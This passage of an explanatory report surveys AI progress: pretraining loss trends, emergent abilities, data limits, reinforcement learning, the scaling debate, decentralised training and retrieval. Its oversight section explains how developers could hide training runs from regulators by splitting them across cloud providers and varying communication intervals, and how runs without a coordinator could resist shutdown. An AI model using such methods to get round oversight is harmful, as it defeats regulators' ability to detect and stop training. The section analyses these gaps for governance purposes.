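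The figures that could settle the matter were secret until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tests each pretrained model on a sample of the company's source code that the model has not seen, and Pachocki reports the average loss, also called log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and by late 2026 OpenAI's models were below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 0.37, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of 0.47. These losses are not comparable with Hoffmann's 1.94, because source code is more predictable than ordinary web text.

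*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees this as finally some evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still works. The sceptics of 2024 had some grounds for doubt, though. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, which was larger.

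More computing does not seem to be the main cause of the acceleration. Pachocki credits long-term research as well as investment in computing, and gives less credit to AI systems that now help to design their successors. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). That figure is only about 170 times what the first row of the table above would take. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and ruled out extra computing as the source of the company's faster progress, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

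The sevenfold figure may be too high. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and thezvi, who doubts this, notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Testing only on code could also exaggerate the trend, since a company that adds more and better code to its training data will improve its models faster on code than on everything else.

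Anthropic's curve offers a check, because the company measured it on its own data. The figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. Claude's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, the company's lowest loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. The November model is unreleased, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237. The two companies use different units, but the changes in slope are still comparable. On this evidence, pretraining has sped up at both companies, but the sevenfold speedup may be limited to OpenAI's code.

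### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, gave the phrase "emergent ability" its usual meaning in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example was an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the 13-billion-parameter version did much better. Larger models also showed sudden gains in unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

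In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave a mark only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is that probability to the tenth power.

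| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that improves steadily at predicting single tokens can seem to acquire a skill all at once if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. When Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the sudden jump became a smooth curve. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

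This explains the shape of many curves, but an all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A bank transfer, for example, needs every digit to be right. The smooth curve also helps a forecaster only if someone tested for the ability in advance and found a way to give partial credit. Some jumps may remain even with partial credit. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that certain abilities stayed at chance level on such scores until a model's loss fell below a threshold.

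On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Those can rise and fall as models grow, which makes the score jump around even while the models get steadily better at predicting the right answer.

Pachocki's essay revives the idea of emergence, but ties new abilities to a model's loss instead of its size. At a loss of about 0.99, a model could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, it could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning. Below 0.8, models gained what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before they began to solve one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does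 not know what they will be.

Schaeffer's arithmetic also applies to the mathematics. If a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, it will succeed in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 90%. A smooth improvement in accuracy per step could therefore have produced the burst of proofs, but mathematicians still went from having no solutions to having many.

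Pachocki's list is weakened as evidence because one company drew up the thresholds after the event, and because the models that solved the problems had also been through reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss cannot fully explain their success. Relatedly, thezvi points out that everything about AI models improves over time, which would make loss and mathematical ability move together even if neither caused the other. Still, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. That fits Chalmers's weak emergence rather well, since engineers chose the training rule and the text and discovered afterwards what the result could do.

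### How much text is left

The data penalty in Hoffmann's formula shrinks only as long as there is more text to train on. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on it, is about 300 trillion tokens, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the 2024 rate, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. In the first version of its estimate, in 2022, Epoch had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. It moved the date back because of findings that well-filtered web pages work about as well as carefully chosen books and articles, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

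We can roughly estimate how close a present-day model comes to this limit. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of Epoch's estimate. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations than that. But many current designs activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they can train on several times more text with the same number of operations, and the true share could be much larger. Either way, the estimated dates have begun to arrive, and loss is falling faster than before.

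Part of the reason is that models now learn from text that other models wrote, which was once a standard worry. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly trained a new copy on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers called this model collapse.

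The cause is largely sampling. Suppose one page in a thousand mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model, trained only on those pages, can't learn it. Real training sets are much larger, but they always contain facts rare enough to drop out in the same way. A likely remedy is to keep the original pages in the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the damage stays limited when each generation trains on the human text plus all the text generated so far.

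Companies also generate text for particular purposes and check it, which Shumailov's experiment did not do. According to Understanding AI, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had kept Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model at the time, in-house and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kaplan lists synthetic data among the main uses of Anthropic's computing. A program can run generated code or verify a generated proof and discard whatever fails. The check adds information, so the remaining text can teach the next model things the previous one got right only occasionally. No comparable check exists for generated history or travel writing, so human-written pages are harder to replace there.

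### What reinforcement learning added

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning starts, so the loss doesn't reflect that stage. Comparing models with the same loss but different abilities can therefore separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning, at least roughly. Kaplan did this with an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the following figures for OpenAI's models.

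| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Both started from almost the same loss as GPT-4o, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, the large model that had disappointed people, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Claude Sonnet's scores also rose without a lower loss, though by less than o3's. Three successive versions had a loss of 0.279 and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

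*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and more computing for each answer all arrived within a few months of each other. Their effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning taught the models to use the extra computing well.

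The table also shows that the same fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added 50 points by itself, but the index rose by only 27, even with a good deal of further reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that points near the top of the index are harder to gain than points in the middle. According to 机器之心, METR also found that progress on the index has sped up much less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. Kaplan concludes that a low loss puts a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

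Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a more careful estimate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their index scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. On these figures, about half of recent progress would have happened with no improvement in pretraining. The estimate was much the same whether Ivanov measured prediction on code or on web pages. It is unknown whether the result also holds at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ivanov doesn't claim that it does.

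Gains from reinforcement learning may be narrower than gains from pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time reasoning models appeared. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

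Pachocki would describe the division of labour differently. On this account, pretraining creates the abilities, and the later stages only "elicit" what the base model could already do in principle. GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning before anyone trained it specially to do so, which led OpenAI to build reasoning models. If reinforcement learning only draws abilities out, a weak base model will soon reach its limit however hard a company trains it. If it adds abilities, a modest base model could improve a great deal, and Kaplan expects that companies would take this approach if they agreed to a cap on pretraining. The figures above cannot decide between the two views, because both predict o3's gain over GPT-4o. A long run of reinforcement learning on a base model as weak as GPT-3.5 would help, but neither company has published one.

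### Whether scale is enough

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks will become generally intelligent if developers give them enough parameters, data and computing power, without any major new idea. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after GPT-3 proved able to learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was for years its best-known advocate among researchers. In December 2024, however, he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because "we have but one internet".

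Critics of scaling made more specific predictions than its supporters did, so their predictions are easier to test. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws describe success at predicting words, not understanding, and that larger models would remain unreliable until engineers combined them with systems that follow explicit rules. Deep learning did not hit a wall, but his complaint about reliability has held up better, since no model met the employee standard in Epoch AI's November test. Today's agents also run code and call search engines, which is at least a loose version of the combination Marcus recommended.

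Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a language model writes one token at a time, so if each token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of staying on course shrinks exponentially with length. As in Schaeffer's calculation, if each token has a 99% chance of staying on course, a ten-token answer does so 90% of the time and a thousand-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. The argument assumes that no later token can repair a mistake. Current reasoning models review and correct their work, and OpenAI's agents finish many research tasks on which they write thousands of tokens. LeCun also held that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world behaves. The language models' failure to load the simulated washing machine gives that claim some support.

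François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, built a test to distinguish intelligence from memory. Each of his ARC puzzles (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new case. Every puzzle uses a new rule, so having read the web should not help much. For years, the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in size. Then in December 2024 a preview of o3, which OpenAI had trained partly on the public practice puzzles, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing. Since GPT-4o and the released o3 have practically the same pretraining loss, better prediction of text cannot account for much of the difference. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to these puzzles. Chollet was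 right that larger pretraining runs alone would not solve his puzzles, but it was wrong to conclude that language models could never solve them.

The strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that greater size is enough and no new ideas are necessary, fits recent events poorly. The gains of 2024 and 2025 depended on a new way of training models to reason, and those of 2026 depended more on research into data and training methods than on bigger runs. Advocates of scale can fairly point out that loss has kept falling, that each fall has brought abilities critics had not expected, and that pretraining revived in 2026 just after many people had declared it dead. They might also answer that the new methods are refinements, and that the basic recipe of a large network, a lot of data and a simple objective is unchanged. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to refute because almost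 any improvement short of a completely different kind of machine would count as a refinement.

Training a larger model on more of the web would not close the gap in memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. The model would know more about the world up to its last crawl, but its parameters would not change during a month of work.

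## Pooling computers over the internet to train one model

Companies pretrain their models in data centres, but even the largest data centre holds only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest sites held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million, and many of these chips may have stood idle for long periods. Decentralised training is the attempt to train one model on such chips, and on the graphics cards in people's homes, by connecting them over ordinary internet links.

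### Why the chips must exchange data

One chip would take far too long to process trillions of tokens, so developers split the text among thousands. In data parallelism, the simplest method, every machine holds a copy of the whole model and processes different text. Each machine then computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that give the direction and strength of the change that would lower the loss on that text. The machines average their gradients and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical and each learns from all the text.

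Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers split the layers among several. For every piece of text, the chips pass activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) forward from layer to layer, then pass gradients back.

Engineers design data centres around this traffic. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. A good home connection carries 0.025 gigabytes per second (200 megabits). The chips also work in lockstep, so one broken chip stops all of them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the broken part and resume from a saved copy. Volunteers' machines may drop out every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little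 progress.

Epoch AI calculated that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, even if the chips did their arithmetic instantly. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and updated the parameters after every 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a machine has to send one number per parameter and receive the averages back. At 32 bits per number, that is 2 × 671 billion × 32, or 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days at a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second.

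The example favors home computers by assuming that each can hold the model. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 671 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes.

### Ways to cut the traffic

Synchronising less often saves the most time. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, every machine starts from the same parameters and trains alone on its own text for a set number of steps. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The machines average these changes, apply the average to the shared starting parameters and begin the next round from the result. Douillard and colleagues found that the machines could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to ten.

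The loss of quality grows with the number of machines. During a round, each copy of the model adapts to its own text, and averaging many diverging copies produces a worse model than constant averaging would. In later tests, going from one machine to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI presents a naive extrapolation in which every further eightfold increase has the same effect. In that case, 10,000 machines would need about six times as many operations as a data centre to reach the same quality, so they would do the useful work of about 1,700.

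Machines can also send smaller messages. Quantisation rounds each number to fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Covenant-72B*. They divided the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change needed 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. This was a 146-fold reduction, and exchanging updates only every 30 steps brought the total to about 4,400-fold. At that rate, Epoch AI's 5,000 years would shrink to just over one year. But every machine downloads every other machine's update, so each machine's downloads grow with the size of the pool.

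Permanently discarding 98% of the changes would damage the model, so each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, a technique known as error feedback. A change that keeps recurring is eventually sent, though late. Machines with little bandwidth must also choose between sending more numbers and reaching more machines. *SPICE* (2026) found that sending fewer numbers to more machines trains a better model and limits the loss of quality as the pool grows.

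None of this helps when a machine is too small to hold the model. Developers then have to split the model's layers among machines, which creates much more traffic. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research built a system for this, Agora, and used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. At each boundary between machines, the model produces 5,120 numbers for every token, or 671 megabits for a text of 4,096 tokens. Sending that over a 200-megabit-per-second link takes more than three seconds, and a training run crosses such boundaries billions of times.

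Pluralis cut this traffic a hundredfold by restricting the model's layers to writing their results in about 51 shared directions, out of the 5,120 that an ordinary model could use. A machine sends 51 numbers per token, and the next machine reconstructs all 5,120 from them exactly. The restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters instead of about 12 billion. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, it did not slow learning.

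This method works better for larger models. Doubling the model's width from 5,120 doubles the traffic across a boundary between machines but quadruples the computing on either side, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

### The main runs and their baselines

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first 10-billion-parameter model that contributors around the world trained together. Up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100 GPUs, trained it on a trillion tokens in total. The machines trained separately for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging updates as 8-bit numbers.

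In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described a much larger run over the internet, which trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with a machine containing at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, could join without permission. At most 20 machines contributed to any round, and the average was 16.9. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time.

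A blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinates the participants. They earn rewards for their work, so letting strangers join creates a risk of cheating. A program called the validator tests a sample of updates by measuring the model's loss on some text before and after applying each one. It also checks whether an update helps more on the text assigned to its sender than on other text. If it doesn't, the sender may have copied someone else's work, and the validator gives it a negative score.

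Lidin and colleagues compared both models with models that developers had trained in data centres. The table gives the scores in percent and the number of operations, estimated with the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions (it is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). In HellaSwag, models complete everyday situations, and in WinoGrande they interpret ambiguous sentences.

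| | INTELLECT-1 | Llama 2 7B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Internet | Data centre | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Operations | 6.0 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
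| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than Llama 2 7B on all four tests, though Llama 2 7B took 40% more operations to train. K2, from the open-source project LLM360, is a better match for Covenant-72B because it took nearly the same number of operations to train. Covenant-72B did slightly better than K2 on two tests and slightly worse on two.

That result is good, but it doesn't show that training over the internet does no harm to a model's quality. Covenant-72B was trained on web text from a dataset that appeared in 2024, a year after Llama 2, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text can improve a model more than any other change a developer makes. Better text could therefore hide a loss in quality caused by poor connections. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. They report that in small experiments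 on identical text, their method did better than ordinary training on some of the tests.

The computers also probably had much faster internet connections than most homes do. Lidin and colleagues report speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But one compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 billion bits, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, twice as long as the whole exchange reportedly took. The figures are probably in megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster than stated.

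Pluralis-8B is closer to the original idea of volunteers with their own machines. It trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's strictly filtered web text. Contributors supplied 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090. About 60 were connected at once, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A joining machine downloaded a slightly outdated copy of its layers, spent 400 steps receiving averages from the others, and then trained for 100 more before its own changes counted.

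Pluralis compared its run with centralised training in two ways. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of chip capacity as the training of a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a cluster of H100s. To compare the quality of learning, the company trained a reference model in a data centre on the same text. The reference model's loss was slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B, whose loss ended at 2.41. But the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000. The reference run also used the same 51 directions and the same sparse averaging, so the comparison measures only the harm from unreliable machines and links, not any harm from the compression.

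The run also depended heavily on its operator. Pluralis supplied 44 machines, which handled the first and last layers entirely and did all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues' figures for each group of layers imply that the first and last groups alone made up 30% of the pooled capacity. Pluralis received requests to join from computers at 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. A run can't simply accept everyone, because copies of the same layers drift further apart as their number grows. Additional volunteers would be more useful for holding extra layers of a bigger model.

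A later run has more parameters than Covenant-72B but much less computing power. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an early run for a model with 100 billion parameters, split into 16 groups of layers, that reached about 65% of data-centre speed. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, and Cruz reports a little over 30% of that. At that speed, the 48 chips would need more than three years to do as many operations as Covenant-72B took. The run shows that a very large model can train in pieces across the internet, but it does not yet show that such training can be completed.

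Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over slow links than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which a machine can do alone with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. It then sends back only its attempts. More than 800 machines did this for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, mention benchmark results suggesting that INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the cause was decentralised training or the reinforcement learning itself.

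### The distance to the largest models

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, had used about 1,000 times as many. The largest decentralised run of each year had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI did not expect them to hold.

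The runs reported in 2026 have not kept up the pace. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues called the largest run of its kind by compute, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, within the range Epoch AI had already given. Pluralis-8B used 3.1 × 10^22, a fifteenth as many, and matching Grok 4 at Pluralis-8B's speed would take about 1,800 years. Twentyfold growth in 2026 would have required a run of about 10^25 operations, and Orion-100B's 48 chips could not do 2% of that in a year.

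The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has meanwhile doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little more than threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report from November 2026, lists 550,000 accelerator chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2. If every participant brought the minimum of eight chips, Covenant-72B had at most about 160 at a time.

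Two older networks suggest how large a pool could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak, more than the 500 largest supercomputers combined at the time. Kryś and colleagues estimate that it had about 280,000 graphics processors. A network with that speed could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners have built hardware and buildings worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, more than any known training run has used.

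Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison. Folding@home could send each volunteer a separate simulation to run, and Kryś and colleagues warn that its raw speed doesn't translate directly into training speed. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a neural network, so Bitcoin shows only how much people will spend on shared hardware when it pays them. Epoch AI concludes from the two cases that today's networks of pooled computers could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. It expects that organisers will fail to gather enough chips this decade, and that bandwidth won't be the main obstacle.

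The gap in training operations may matter less than it did a year ago. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is about 200 times what Covenant-72B took and five times what a pool as fast as Folding@home could do in 100 days. But those models also depended on research, which volunteers can't supply by adding more graphics cards.

Large companies are more likely to use these techniques to connect their own data centres. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed rather than decentralised training, because one company coordinates the run. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies do this because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that linked sites using 10 gigawatts could do 5 × 10^28 operations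 in about 100 days, 100 times as many as training Grok 4 took. These companies can also use any method that helps volunteers, and they can connect their sites with dedicated fibre.

### What a pool adds to the model

Pooling has added no new ability compared with a data centre that does the same number of operations. All the methods above are meant to imitate ordinary training, and they use the same kind of text and loss, so at best they could produce the same model. Covenant-72B scores about as well as K2, and Pluralis-8B learned slightly less than its reference.

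The network also becomes unnecessary once training ends. Anyone can download Covenant-72B and run it on a single server. Pluralis, however, intends to keep its models spread across participants. No participant in the Agora system holds all the parameters, and the company hopes that this will let contributors share any revenue from the model. Such a model would need the network to run, but only because no one has all the parameters. The same parameters on one machine would give the same answers much faster.

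Pooling computers over the internet could give a model new abilities if the pool grew larger than any data centre, since bigger training runs have often brought new abilities. No single company could have trained a model of that size alone. Today's pools would have to grow about a thousandfold to get there.

A more promising possibility is training on data that no single company can get. Hospitals, carmakers and phone users hold enormous amounts of private data that they won't send to an AI company. In federated learning, each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the parameters. Kryś and colleagues think that decentralised training may have an advantage here. The model might learn things that no model in a data centre could, though it would learn them from the data, and the connections would only provide access. The evidence is still thin. *Democratizing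 LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for universities and other institutions to train models together, but tests pretraining only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

Pooled training gives a group of computers a shared objective, which the internet as a whole lacks. Every machine in the Pluralis run worked to lower the same loss, and a common procedure corrected all of them. The machines shared an objective because engineers chose it, wrote the software and decided who could join. Pooled training is a deliberate way to build a single model, so it offers little support for the idea that general intelligence could arise without anyone building it.

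### What it changes for oversight

Many proposals for regulating AI depend on training happening in a few very large data centres, which use as much power as a city, belong to a handful of companies and are hard to hide. Governments can also use the number of operations used in training as a rough guide to how capable a model is. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that number, but a training run on a network as fast as Folding@home could exceed it.

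Kryś and colleagues describe several ways low-communication methods weaken this approach. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could use what they call compute structuring, dividing a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only a modest job. Regular bursts of traffic between the sites might reveal the run, but INTELLECT-1's machines went 38 minutes at a time without communicating, and a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern. Detecting such a run would require cloud companies to share information about their customers, and the systems for sharing it are not developing fast enough.

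Runs could also become harder to shut down if the participants coordinated entirely among themselves, because no company or server would be in control and a government would have nobody to order to stop. None of the runs described here worked that way. Pluralis decided which machines to admit and could expel any of them by refusing to renew its credentials. It could also have ended the run by switching off its own machines, which held the first and last layers. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to select each round's updates and on Cloudflare, a large internet company, to store them. But Pluralis's stated goal is a system that needs no central coordinator, so regulators can't count on these controls remaining.

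The number of training operations is also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. Covenant-72B is similar to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, in parameters and training operations, so decentralised training is about four years behind in scale. Each year, better data and methods let developers, including those in decentralised projects, do more with the same number of operations. In a few years, a pool may therefore be able to produce abilities that require a giant data centre today, even if pools never catch up in size. Contributors also tend to publish the trained model. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, and closing the network that trained it would not remove the existing copies.

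Controls on chips would still have an effect, because decentralised training needs at least as many operations as centralised training and usually more. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep their lead and export controls to remain useful. They suggest focusing the controls more on fast memory and on the links between chips inside a server, which slow internet connections can't replace. Regulators would also find most of the powerful hardware in commercial data centres, whose owners can identify the renters. Orion-100B's chips were in such data centres, and the eight-chip servers that Covenant-72B required usually are too.

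## Giving a model live access to stored knowledge

A language model's knowledge ends where its training text ends. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, but its knowledge ends in June, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A trained model connected to the web or a private library can look up things it never learned or learned badly. Unlike in pooled training, the model uses the network while it answers, and the baseline for comparison is the same model with lookup switched off.

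### How a lookup works

The basic method is called retrieval. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the library into passages, and a separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too. The program multiplies the question's numbers by each passage's numbers, pair by pair, adds up the products and picks the passages with the highest totals. It puts their text in front of the question, and the language model then writes its answer.

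Suppose the question is "Where do bees store honey?" and its vector is (0.9, 0.1). The passage "Workers fill wax cells with nectar" has the vector (0.8, 0.2), so its total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The passage "Honey is a common term of affection" has the vector (0.1, 0.9) and a total of 0.18. The program picks the passage about wax cells, although it shares no word with the question. BM25, an older keyword method that scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, would pick the second passage. Real vectors are much longer. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, used 1,024 numbers for each 100-word passage.

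Some early designs built the lookup into the model. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, described RETRO, which searched a database of 2 trillion tokens for passages resembling the text it had just read and used them to predict what came next. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters, so retrieval could apparently replace many of a model's parameters. But RETRO needed special components to take in the passages. Most developers chose the simpler method of pasting the passages into an ordinary model's input, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues had named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. Later, developers also gave models a search engine to use as a tool.

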